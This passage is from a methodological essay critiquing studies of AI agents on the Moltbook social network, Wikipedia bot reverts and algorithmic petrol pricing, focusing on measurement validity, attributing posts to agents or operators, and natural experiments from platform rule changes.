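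Li, Li and Zhou's dataset ends on 8 February, the day before the busiest day in Ayan's records. Of the 371,221 posts on 9 February, 96% were commands to claim, or "mint", digital tokens that owners can later move to a blockchain. Outside developers had devised a protocol called MBC-20, under which an agent posts a short line of code naming a token and an amount. A separate website reads the posts and credits the tokens to the agent, so nobody needs to reply.

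Ayan separated these posts from the rest with a filter that looked for minting code, commands to launch new tokens, and wallet registrations. It classified 62.8% of all posts as transactions. Transactions and conversation came mostly from different agents. Of the 172,738 agents that posted, 63.7% posted only transactions, 32.7% only conversation, and 3.7% both.

The mixture distorts even simple statistics. On the whole site, 28.0% of posts received a comment. The figure was 8.2% for transactions and 61.3% for conversation, and the overall rate is just their weighted average:

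0.628 × 8.2% + 0.372 × 61.3% ≈ 28.0%

Neither group behaves like the average. Li, Li and Zhou stopped collecting data before the peak and removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times. In their data, 81% of posts had comments. Moltbook can look like a lively forum or a nearly silent one, depending on the sample.

Whether to include minting posts also affects the reward tests. These posts make up 57.2% of the dataset of Feng and colleagues, who excluded minting communities when they studied how agents object to unwelcome posts but do not describe doing so for the upvote tests. An agent that started minting after its top post would appear to drift from its persona, even if votes did not cause the switch. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since Ayan found that agents active in both groups moved from minting to conversation more often than the reverse.

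Filtering out transactions explains the posts that got no replies, but not why comments are so rarely reciprocated. Ayan argues that earlier researchers found low reciprocity partly because they mixed transactions with conversation, but his own estimate for conversation alone, 2.69%, is lower than the estimates from the mixed datasets.

The filtered sample also does not suit every purpose. Minting posts are noise in a study of conversation, but in a study of correlated behaviour, the more than 100,000 agents issuing nearly identical commands are the main evidence, and deleting repeated posts would remove it. The two groups also affected each other, although their members were separate. Feng and colleagues found minting posts in 47 of 160 submolts that had nothing to do with tokens, and agents in 21 of those submolts complained about them.

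### Wikipedia's bots

An older dispute concerns what a measure means once researchers have settled on a population. Wikipedia has long relied on bots, simple programs that correct links, remove vandalism and do other routine editing. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) analyzed reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of an article and so undo someone else's change. Earlier researchers had used repeated reverts as a sign of conflict between human editors. The paper applied this idea to bots in 13 language editions, using records from 2001 to 2010.

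On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. To follow a pair of editors, human or bot, over time, Tsvetkova and colleagues started a count at zero, added one whenever the first reverted the second, and subtracted one whenever the second reverted the first. The count mostly moved in one direction for pairs of people but tended to go back and forth for pairs of bots, typically with about a month between reverts. Some of these bot exchanges lasted for years. The researchers called them "fights" and attributed them to the lack of formal coordination between the bots' owners.

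Bots make far more edits than people, which weakens the comparison of their revert counts. About 0.2% of the English bots' edits reverted another bot, whereas 7.9% of people's edits reverted another person. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the bots' higher count did not mean they fought more, and that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions.

To find out what the bots had been doing, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another from seven language editions up to 2016. Of these reverts, 561,936 were in articles. The median revert in an article came 62 days after the original edit. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot did not revert back on the same page.

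That last figure seems to contradict the earlier study, in which 46% of the English bot pairs had reverted each other, only because the two studies counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker followed each pair page by page. Two bots that maintain links can each undo the other's work on hundreds of different pages without ever reverting each other on the same page.

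In 2009, human editors twice renamed Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States. After the first change, a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to lead to the new title. After the second, DarknessBot updated the link again, which restored the earlier text and therefore counted as a revert. Both bots ran the same code and had the same purpose. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 bot edits in three weeks. It was removing, with the approval of Wikipedia's editors, links that a central database had made redundant.

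To count such cases, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by their edit summaries, the short notes attached to bots' edits to explain their purpose. Link and redirect maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles, and at most 4% might have been conflict. That share fell to about 0.5% when they counted only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page.

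Some conflicts were genuine. Mathbot and FrescoBot formatted the same link differently and undid each other's edits for over two years before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a fault made CyberBot II delete references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times. CyberBot II labeled its deletions as source rescues in its edit summaries, so a researcher who relied only on the summaries would have classified the deletions as maintenance.

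The problem is construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is named after. The earlier study's counts may all have been correct, and a revert may be a fair sign of conflict between people, who usually undo an edit because they object to it. But bots also undo edits because a title has changed or a notice has expired. Geiger and Halfaker had the advantage of long experience as Wikipedia contributors, and one of them worked for the foundation that runs the site. That gave them a possible interest in defending it, but they published their data and code for others to check.

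### Checking the measures

Reading a sample of records by hand would have exposed the problem with reverts early. It helps most when the sample covers each category separately. Geiger and Halfaker read 1% of the reverts in large categories and 100 from each small one, which led them to correct their sorting rules. A purely random sample can include too few of the rare records that matter. The 10a Labs study *No Agent's Land* puts the share of harmful posts at 18.28%, based on labels assigned by a language model. Only 1.5% of posts were malicious, meaning they contained technical attacks such as password theft, so a random sample of 400 posts would include about six of them.

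10a Labs had a security specialist review the malicious posts separately. Its staff also checked about 400 posts across all categories, and disagreed with the model most often over the label "manipulative". Since toxic and manipulative posts make up about nine tenths of the harmful total, the 1.5% figure for malicious posts is more reliable than the 18.28% figure for all harmful posts.

A null model shows what a measure would look like if the effect under study did not exist. Researchers usually build one by shuffling the data, and they have to decide what the shuffle leaves intact. Li, Li and Zhou kept each agent's posts in order and moved only the scores. If they had also exchanged posts between agents, they would have removed each agent's habitual subjects along with any response to votes, and the real data would have differed from the baseline even if agents ignored votes. With millions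 of records, almost any departure from a poor baseline will be statistically significant, so significance is little help in choosing between baselines.

Comparisons between agents and people need their own justification. Feng and colleagues found less conflict in Moltbook comments than in Reddit comments, and took this as a sign that agents avoid confrontation. But the two sets may also differ in subject, moderation and thread length, and the model that labelled them may label polite attacks as harmless. A fairer comparison would match threads by subject and have people check the labels in both sets.

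Some measures of human interaction may not apply to AI agents. On a human forum, a quick reply suggests interest. On Moltbook, the median first comment arrived 18.5 minutes after the post, according to Ayan, but many agents act only when a timer, known as a heartbeat, triggers them. The delay may depend more on the timers than on the posts, and the public records do not include the agents' schedules.

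## Telling an agent's own actions from its operator's

Moltbook's public records show which account posted what and when, but not who decided on the post. Ten accounts that agree in a thread could be ten agents with ten owners, ten agents that one person set up with the same instructions, or one person typing under ten names. Attribution means establishing which agent, operator or platform rule produced an action. An operator is the person who sets up and runs an agent, and is usually its principal too.

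Moltbook did little to help distinguish agents' actions from those of their operators. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script, and a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Wiz was also able to edit existing posts, so some of the earliest recorded posts may differ from what the accounts published.

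The ratio of 88 to 1 is based on registered agents, most of which never posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X and 22,020 agents that had posted or commented by 5 February. If the two figures cover the same agents, there were only about 1.2 active agents per owner account. But one person may have several owner accounts. About 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, which may mean that people opened them just to register agents.

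### Degrees of control

Researchers can know who owns an agent without knowing how much of its behavior the owner decided. An owner can tell an agent to "be helpful" and leave it alone, give it a personality and a list of subjects, ask for a post on a particular topic, or dictate the exact words. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, but adds that some operators probably give theirs a lot of freedom.

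Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, conjecture that no one can tell from public data whether an agent composed a particular post on its own. For any post, an owner could have written a private instruction that would produce the same text, in the same community, at the same time. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the two cases look identical in the data. The conjecture depends on the instructions staying private. They allow an exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have typed a prompt, because that response was probably automatic. A slower response could be either automatic or prompted.

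The argument applies only to single posts, so groups of agents may still differ on average. Li's method is the most detailed attempt to measure such a difference.

### Li's timing method

Li started from the agents' heartbeat timers. Moltbook's instruction file told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner's prompts can come at any time and should make the intervals irregular. To measure regularity, Li used the coefficient of variation:

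CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours between posts but scores 1.3.

Li calculated the score for every agent with at least five posts, after discarding intervals shorter than one second as duplicates. Li excluded comments because an agent may answer a mention at any moment. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear.

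These percentages leave out the 82% of agents in the data that had posted fewer than five times. Li's data are also incomplete. He describes his 226,938 posts, which run to 10 February, as exhaustive, but *Behind the Prompt* uses 370,737 posts from a period that ended two days earlier and estimates that those are about half of the site's total.

A more basic difficulty is that the heartbeat triggers a visit and not necessarily a post. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, posts with probability p each time, and never hears from its owner. Over a long period its score will be close to

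CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its visits scores 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them scores 0.95. The score falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posts selectively will therefore usually land in the unclear group, even if nobody prompts it. Hardware can have the same effect, because OpenClaw, the program that runs most of these agents, works on the owner's machine. An agent that posts at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00 and stops overnight because its owner has closed the laptop scores 0.58.

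The 44-hour shutdown that Li later uses to test the method causes a larger error. Take an agent with eight intervals between posts, seven of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean is 9 hours, the standard deviation is 13.2 hours, and the score is about 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. For n intervals, one of which is the gap, the score is

CoV = 10√(n − 1) ÷ (n + 10)

This stays above 1.0 for any n from 4 to 77. An agent that posts every four hours over two weeks, including the gap, produces about 74 intervals. So an agent with perfect timing before and after the shutdown would count as human-influenced however long it had been posting.

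Removing the gap before the calculation would eliminate the error, but Li doesn't mention doing this in his description of the method, which excludes only intervals under one second. His results for shorter periods also suggest that the gap matters. Between 3 and 6 February, after the restart, 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous, and between 7 and 10 February 39.3% did, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. Some of that difference may instead arise because an agent has less time to change its habits in a few days than in two weeks.

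Moltbook also changed the heartbeat interval during the study, shortening it from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). In an extreme case, an agent that posted at every visit, for two days under the old interval and five days under the new one, would score about 1.1, and Li's method would attribute the platform's change to the agent's owner.

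Errors in the other direction are possible too. Li acknowledges that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals, and an agent that publishes its owner's exact words every four hours would count as autonomous. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* ran its own agents on Moltbook, so we know who controlled them. The researchers woke each agent every 20 minutes and restarted sessions by hand when a server or rate limit interrupted them. The restarts would have made the timing less regular, although nobody was writing the posts.

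*Form Without Function* interprets irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents that were still running, 99 had irregular intervals, with typical gaps under four minutes. The paper treats these bursts as a sign of automation because no person could post so fast. It counted comments as well as posts, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a high irregularity score evidently can't distinguish a person from a script that works in bursts.

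In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) looked for a four-hour rhythm in the site's overall activity during the first week and found almost none. This isn't strong evidence against heartbeats, because agents that started at different times would wake at different times, so their rhythms would cancel out.

### The shutdown test

Li had no list of agents known to be under human control, so he relied on a natural experiment. He reports that a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of authors overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first, and that the timing method had therefore identified them correctly.

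The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that the same paper reports for irregular authors. It comes from the paper's first version, dated 7 February, in which Li classified 7,807 authors with at least three posts and found 2,877 of them irregular. Five days later he raised the minimum to five posts, extended the period and reclassified everyone, but he kept both percentages in the shutdown test and the same test statistic to two decimal places. The shutdown test in the second version therefore appears to be based on the old classification, though the paper uses it to support the new one.

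| | First version, 7 February | Second version, 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Comments per thread, autonomous and human-influenced authors | 24.8 and 21.8 | 14.7 and 24.3 |
| Timing associated with content and ownership | Yes | No |

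Updating the percentages would not fix the test, because the gap affects it too. If an agent posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart, the long gap between those posts is usually enough to make it count as irregular. Agents that joined later or never returned have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than the average author even if timing had nothing to do with human control. A fairer test would score each agent only on its posts from before the shutdown, then check which agents came back first.

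The method's predictions are also unclear. If every agent needed its owner to log it in again, the order of return shows how quickly owners noticed the problem, not who writes the posts. Li contradicts that premise elsewhere in the second version, where he says that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual work and resumed before their owners did. He presents this as support for the method too.

Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li puts it between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere he gives the start date as 1 February, which would make it 44 hours if it began at the same time of day. But his data include 101 comments from just four accounts on 2 February, and Eziz's archive has a continuous stream of comments from early that day until the evening of 4 February. The site may have been down for some users or for part of the time, but it can't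 have been down for everyone the whole time. If part of the gap comes from Li's data collection, agents that posted steadily through it would wrongly appear to have stopped.

Li also compared timing with two other possible signs of human involvement: promotional or task-like content, and the kind of X account that owned the agent. In the first version, irregular agents scored higher on the content measure and more often had owners with no followers (28.5% of the most irregular agents, against 18.3% of the most regular). Li wrote that if timing reflected only random variation, he would expect it to have no relationship with content or ownership. In the second version, it had no relationship with either (P = 0.20 and P = 0.42), and he described the three signals as separate dimensions of human influence. They may be separate, but by the first version's standard this result counts against the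 method.

*Behind the Prompt* grouped accounts by karma, confirmed email, a linked owner and similar signals, and found that the better-validated accounts posted less regularly. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Li's first version, where the throwaway accounts were the irregular ones.

Li's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made headlines, such as those in which agents claimed to be conscious or founded a religion called Crustafarianism. He traced six such themes to the first account that posted each. Only four of those accounts had a timing score, and none of the four posted at regular times. But if 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

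Li also found that the themes took up a smaller share of posts after the restart, and inferred that they had depended on human effort. But new posts on other subjects would also have lowered their share. For the three themes with figures in both versions, the decline grew when Li added five more days of data, as one would expect from dilution. For anti-human posts, it grew from 3.1-fold to 7.2-fold. People may still have staged much of this material, and some of the evidence for that doesn't depend on timing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on the site.

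### Signs of a shared owner

Telling whether several accounts belong to one person is easier, because a person who runs many accounts tends to leave similar traces in all of them. *Agents in the Wild* looked for duplicate text, numbered names, accounts active in the same ten-minute windows, and accounts that replied to themselves. It found at least one of these signs in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. The largest group of similar names had 141 numbered variants, and the two most closely matched accounts were both active in 61 of 64 time windows.

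Some of these signs are weaker than they look. The most repeated text, one of the token-minting commands, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, but these commands follow a fixed format, so unconnected owners would have posted identical text. The 13.7% could also be too low, since an owner who varies the names, text and timing would escape all four checks.

Li found four accounts that wrote 32.4% of all comments collected up to 5 February and posted nearly all of theirs on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, and Li concluded that one person ran all four. But *Agents in the Wild* reports that the median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds, so independent programs watching the same feed could also have commented close together. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which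 Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator. Their sudden start on the same day is harder to explain as coincidence.

*Agents in the Wild* also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. The pattern suggests where owners live, but agents acting without any prompting would also produce it if their owners switched off their computers at night.

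### Records that would settle attribution

Better records would answer most of these questions, but they are private, and each kind has a cost.

The simplest approach is to give each agent a permanent identifier that is attached to everything it does. On Moltbook, an account name shows only that someone had the account's secret key, and for a time anyone could have copied those keys from the database. An identifier tied to the running program would show whether two accounts belonged to the same agent and let researchers follow an agent from one site to another. Everyone else could follow it too, so an agent that books travel on one site and discusses its owner's health on another could reveal a lot about that person. No such identifier appears in the public data. Even a reliable one wouldn't show who wrote a post, because an owner could give the agent their own text to post.

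Logs of prompts and tool calls come closest to showing whether an action was the agent's own or its operator's. They would show whether the owner asked for a post, what the agent had read beforehand, and which of its actions failed. The natural place to keep them is the owner's computer, but the owner could edit or delete them there. The company that supplies the language model also receives the prompts and may keep copies for a time. These logs are the most intrusive records, because an agent with access to someone's email and files will have private material in its context. Even Moltbook's private messages between agents, which Wiz found unprotected, contained passwords to outside services.

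Moltbook could test Li's idea directly with a less intrusive log. Agents that follow Moltbook's instructions download a file from its server at each heartbeat. If the company logs those downloads, it could check which posts came shortly after one. A post with no recent download probably had some other trigger, such as a prompt from the owner. The log would show when an owner's computer was on, and perhaps its network address, but none of the owner's conversations.

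The last kind of record is the link from each agent to its principal. Moltbook has this link for agents whose owners have claimed them, and its database held the owners' email addresses and X names. But only about 9% of the comments in Eziz's first-week archive came from claimed agents. To protect owners, the company could replace each name with a random code, so that researchers could see which accounts belonged together without learning whose they were. This would protect owners only partly, because agents' public profiles show their owners' X names. Anyone who recognised one agent could use the code to find its owner's other agents, including any registered under another name.

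Researchers without these records can ask the owners. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) began with 30,076 agents that posted on a regular schedule, and found 2,525 with enough data and an owner they could identify through X. They interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. All 11 interviewees had configured their agents themselves and given them varying amounts of guidance or source material. Interviews provide direct evidence of the owners' involvement, which timestamps can't, but this evidence comes from a small group of people who were easy to find and willing to talk. All 11 were men, and eight worked in technology.

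Research on financial markets shows how much private records can add. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races between automated traders. When news makes a trader's offer to buy or sell outdated, that trader tries to cancel it while fast traders try to accept it. The exchange carries out whichever message arrives first, and the others fail. Ordinary market data show the successful trade but not the failed attempts, so a race looks like any other trade.

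The researchers obtained the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the ones that failed. They looked for races, in which several firms tried to act on the same price almost simultaneously and at least one failed. In the largest companies' shares, races happened about once a minute per stock. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Because the messages identified the firms, the researchers could also see that six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. Two of the three authors worked at the UK's financial regulator, which has the power to demand such records.

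Moltbook's public data have a similar gap. They include some failures, such as posts that didn't pass the site's verification check, but omit replies blocked by a rate limit and visits when an agent read the feed without posting. An agent whose reply was blocked looks the same as one that ignored the comment. Blocked replies could therefore account for some of the very low reciprocity that researchers have measured on the site, but determining how much would require the company's own logs.

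## Natural experiments

Even complete logs would not show whether agents influence one another. Suppose agents that comment on each other's posts also tend to write about the same subjects. One agent may have copied the other, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two other common explanations, homophily and environmental confounding. Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. In the paper's example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and both gain weight because of their injuries. Anyone who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that one friend's weight had affected the other's. Environmental confounding arises because people with ties often share surroundings that affect them all.

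Both problems are probably worse among agents than among people. Agents that run on the same model and have similar personas are likely to pick the same posts to answer, and every agent on Moltbook can read the same instruction files. A researcher could try to compare only agents that are alike in all relevant respects, but the public records omit the model and the owner's private instructions.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that separating influence from similarity requires strong assumptions. They gave simple examples in which the direction of ties fails to separate them. If agent A follows agent B but B doesn't follow A, influence should run only from B to A, but a stronger correlation in that direction can appear without any influence. They also showed that imitation alone can create a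 correlation between individuals' lasting traits and their choices, which can be mistaken for an effect of the traits. If agents running on one model often write about consciousness, the model may be responsible, or a few of them may have started and their contacts copied them.

### Comparing changes

The simplest way to use a natural experiment, such as a platform's own change of rules, is to compare an outcome before and after the change, but anything else that happened at the same time will distort the result. A difference-in-differences comparison deals with this by subtracting the change in a group that was not affected:

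effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Suppose a platform limits comments in community A but not in community B. Comments in A fall from 50 a day to 30, and comments in B fall from 40 to 35. The estimated effect of the limit is (30 − 50) − (35 − 40) = −15 comments a day. Researchers attribute the rest of A's decline, five comments a day, to whatever also reduced comments in B.

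This comparison assumes that without the limit, A would have lost as many comments as B did. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether comment counts in the two communities rose and fell together in earlier weeks. The method also assumes that the limit in A has no effect on B, which is doubtful when agents can move between communities. If five of the 35 daily comments in B came from agents that the limit had driven out of A, B would have fallen to 30 without them, and the true effect on A would be −10 instead of −15.

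The change also has to suit the question. Researchers can use a rule that affects every agent at once to study how agents respond to the platform, but they can learn little from it about how agents respond to one another. To study that, they need a change that affects some agents but not their contacts, or that affects different numbers of agents in otherwise similar groups.

### Six rule changes on Moltbook

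Moltbook's instruction files changed several times, each time for the whole platform. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 copies of three of these files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. One file describes what agents can do on the site, another is the checklist that agents fetch and follow at each heartbeat, and the third sets limits. They compared successive copies from 30 January to 5 March 2026 and identified six changes. They then compared the site's activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

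| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median time to first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions fell 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96 per new agent |
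| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell 83%; their share fell from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day rose 160%; share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat checklist, including an instruction not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day fell 48% |

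Zerhoudi and colleagues call these changes natural experiments and describe their effects as causal. But each rule applied to every agent it concerned from the same date, and the researchers didn't compare the results with an untreated group. The site was also changing rapidly for other reasons. On one day between 4 and 6 February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments. On 11 and 12 February, posts reached 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute both shifts to the instruction files, but none of the six changes falls between 9 and 13 February, and the nearest earlier one restricted new agents. The token-minting craze, which outside developers had started, is a more likely cause of the surge in posts.

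That surge came in the week before the cryptocurrency rule, so the 83% drop in cryptocurrency posts in the main community, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, started from an unusually high level. The published figures allow a rough correction. Dividing the two counts by cryptocurrency's share of posts in each period gives about 59,400 posts a day in the whole community before the rule and 11,700 after it. Posts on other subjects, which the rule did not restrict, therefore fell by about 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500.

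If cryptocurrency posts had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day after the rule. The actual number was about 900 lower, a far smaller effect than the raw fall of 19,900. This comparison uses percentages because the other group started with more posts, so subtracting the raw changes would misleadingly suggest that the rule had added almost 8,000 cryptocurrency posts a day. Even the estimate of 900 could be wrong, since minting agents may have been leaving faster than others for reasons unrelated to the rule.

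The limits on new agents had a larger effect, but it is hard to interpret. New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day under a limit of three, so some must have exceeded it. Posts barely changed, so almost all of the fall in total actions came from comments. First-day comments, calculated by subtracting posts from total actions, fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, although the rule allowed 20.

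A limit of 20 could lower the average that far if a few accounts had written nearly all the comments. Li found four prolific accounts that could have done this. They posted nearly all their comments on 5 February, and if that was also their first day on the site, they alone would have raised the earlier average considerably. The rule would then have mainly stopped a few very active accounts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that it changed the first day of every new agent.

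The mix of new agents also changed. There were 24,478 of them in the week before the limits and 68,629 in the week after, when many agents joined only to mint tokens and never commented. If the later group had contained as many ordinary newcomers as the earlier one, each still writing 29 comments, and the rest had written none, the average would have fallen to about 10 without any new rule. It fell to 0.4, so either the limits had a real effect or there were fewer ordinary newcomers than in the week before. A better test would use agents that were two or three days old, which the limits didn't cover. If their comments collapsed in the same week, the limits were not the main cause.

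On 25 February, two rules changed at once, so the data can't separate their effects. Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, although the puzzle should have made posting harder. Most of the added posts had not passed verification. Verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while posts awaiting verification rose from about 3,500 to 21,100. Counting all attempts therefore greatly overstates the growth in posts readers could see. The date verification began is also uncertain, because the archived instruction file shows when its text changed, which may not be when the site's software changed. In the week before the puzzle appeared in the file, 60.3% of posts already had "verified" status and 10.9% had failed, so some form of verification was already running unless the site added these labels later.

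In the last comparison, posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, but the first figure was high following the February changes, and the second is still 45% above the average for the week before 25 February. Part of the decline may be the end of a temporary surge. Zerhoudi and colleagues divided their data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine captured the new checklist, although they believe the change happened around 1 March. If they are right, about four of the seven "before" days came after the change. They attribute the fall directly to the instruction not to post just because time had passed, but the same redesign also cut the checklist from eight steps to four and told agents to reply to activity on their own posts first.

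The lack of an effect from the comment limit is not strong evidence either. The data start on 27 January, only four days before the limit, and the week after the limit included the 44-hour shutdown and the change to a 30-minute heartbeat. It is also unclear how consistently the site enforced the limit. The most active agent still running near the end of the study made 58,995 posts and comments in 40 days. Under the limit of 100 comments a day, only about 4,000 of these could have been comments.

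### Instructions or the model?

Zerhoudi and colleagues use these comparisons to divide the agents' behaviour into instruction-driven and model-driven. In their classification, instruction-driven behaviour shifted after a rule change and includes posting volume, response speed, spam and upvotes. Model-driven behaviour persisted through all six changes and includes the agents' similar self-descriptions, flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and failure to return to their own threads.

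The first half of this division is plausible. Agents fetch the checklist and carry it out, so the files must affect some of what they do. The main community received 63.4% of all posts, which fits this explanation because every code example in the archived files posted there. But a shift after a rule change doesn't show that the rule caused it, as the cryptocurrency posts demonstrate. Spam and posting volume also depend on owners who come to the site to mint tokens.

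The evidence for the second half is weaker. None of the six changes asked agents to alter their tone or vocabulary, so it's unsurprising that these stayed the same. They could come from the model, unchanged parts of the instruction files, OpenClaw's default settings, or agents copying one another. To attribute them to the model, a researcher would have to compare agents running on different models under the same instructions. The public profiles are of little use for this, since only 1.5% of agents name a model in their self-description, and 89% of those name Claude.

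Zerhoudi and colleagues classify agents' absence from threads they started as model-driven, but they also attribute it to the agents' checklist, which had no step telling them to look for replies. The March redesign added that step and made it the first priority. Agents took part in 13.1% of their own threads before the redesign and 12.7% after it. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the effect needs more time, although they describe other instruction-driven behaviour as changing overnight.

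This matters for their broader conclusion that agents ignore general advice until it becomes an explicit step. Their main example is upvoting. After the redesign, which told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. These four days of data barely support the conclusion. It may still be right, since it fits the small corrected effect of the cryptocurrency rule, which was a sentence in a reference file rather than a step in the checklist.

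### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The Moltbook changes applied to all agents at once, so they could not show how agents affect one another. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, came closer because some stations adopted pricing software and their neighbours did not. The software was not built on language models, but its developers claim that most customers let it set prices without human intervention. The study found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

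Germany requires stations to report price changes in real time, which gave the researchers a detailed record of prices but not of who had bought the software. They had to infer adoption from the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the method in a summary with the same main title. The researchers tracked four markers of automated pricing at each station:

- the number of price changes per day
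- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to shocks in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

For each marker, they tested every week as a possible turning point and chose the week with the largest difference in behaviour before and after it. A station counted as an adopter if the turning points for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017, when, according to its sellers' promotional material, the software became widely available.

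Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a station may adopt for reasons that also affect its margins, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but should affect margins in no other way. A decision by the brand's headquarters could serve this purpose, because headquarters can subsidise software or train staff. The researchers couldn't observe that decision, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

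That average could reflect better pricing by each station separately. Software might predict demand more accurately or follow wholesale costs more closely, and a station would benefit from either even if its rivals set prices by hand. Comparing markets by the number of adopters helps to separate this from an interaction effect. If M is the average margin in a market with two stations, the interaction is

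(M both − M one) − (M one − M none)

The interaction is the effect of the second station's adoption minus the effect of the first's. If the software only improved each station's own pricing, the two effects would be about equal and the interaction would be near zero. In the January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, margins did not change when one station adopted, but they were 3.2 cents per litre higher when both did. The interaction is therefore (3.2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 3.2 cents, or the whole increase. Margins showed no statistically significant change at stations without a competitor in their postcode, which is also evidence against better forecasts as the only explanation.

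The size of the effect is less settled than its pattern. The abstract of Assad's 2020 working paper reports a 28% rise in margins when both stations adopted. The 2021 draft puts it at 38%, and Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper gives almost 40% for markets with two or three stations. MSI's announcement of a webinar by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. The definition of adoption also changed, from two of three markers in 2021, which identified about 30% of stations, to two of four. The contrast between partial and complete adoption appeared under both definitions, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the exact definition used.

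### Objections to the petrol study

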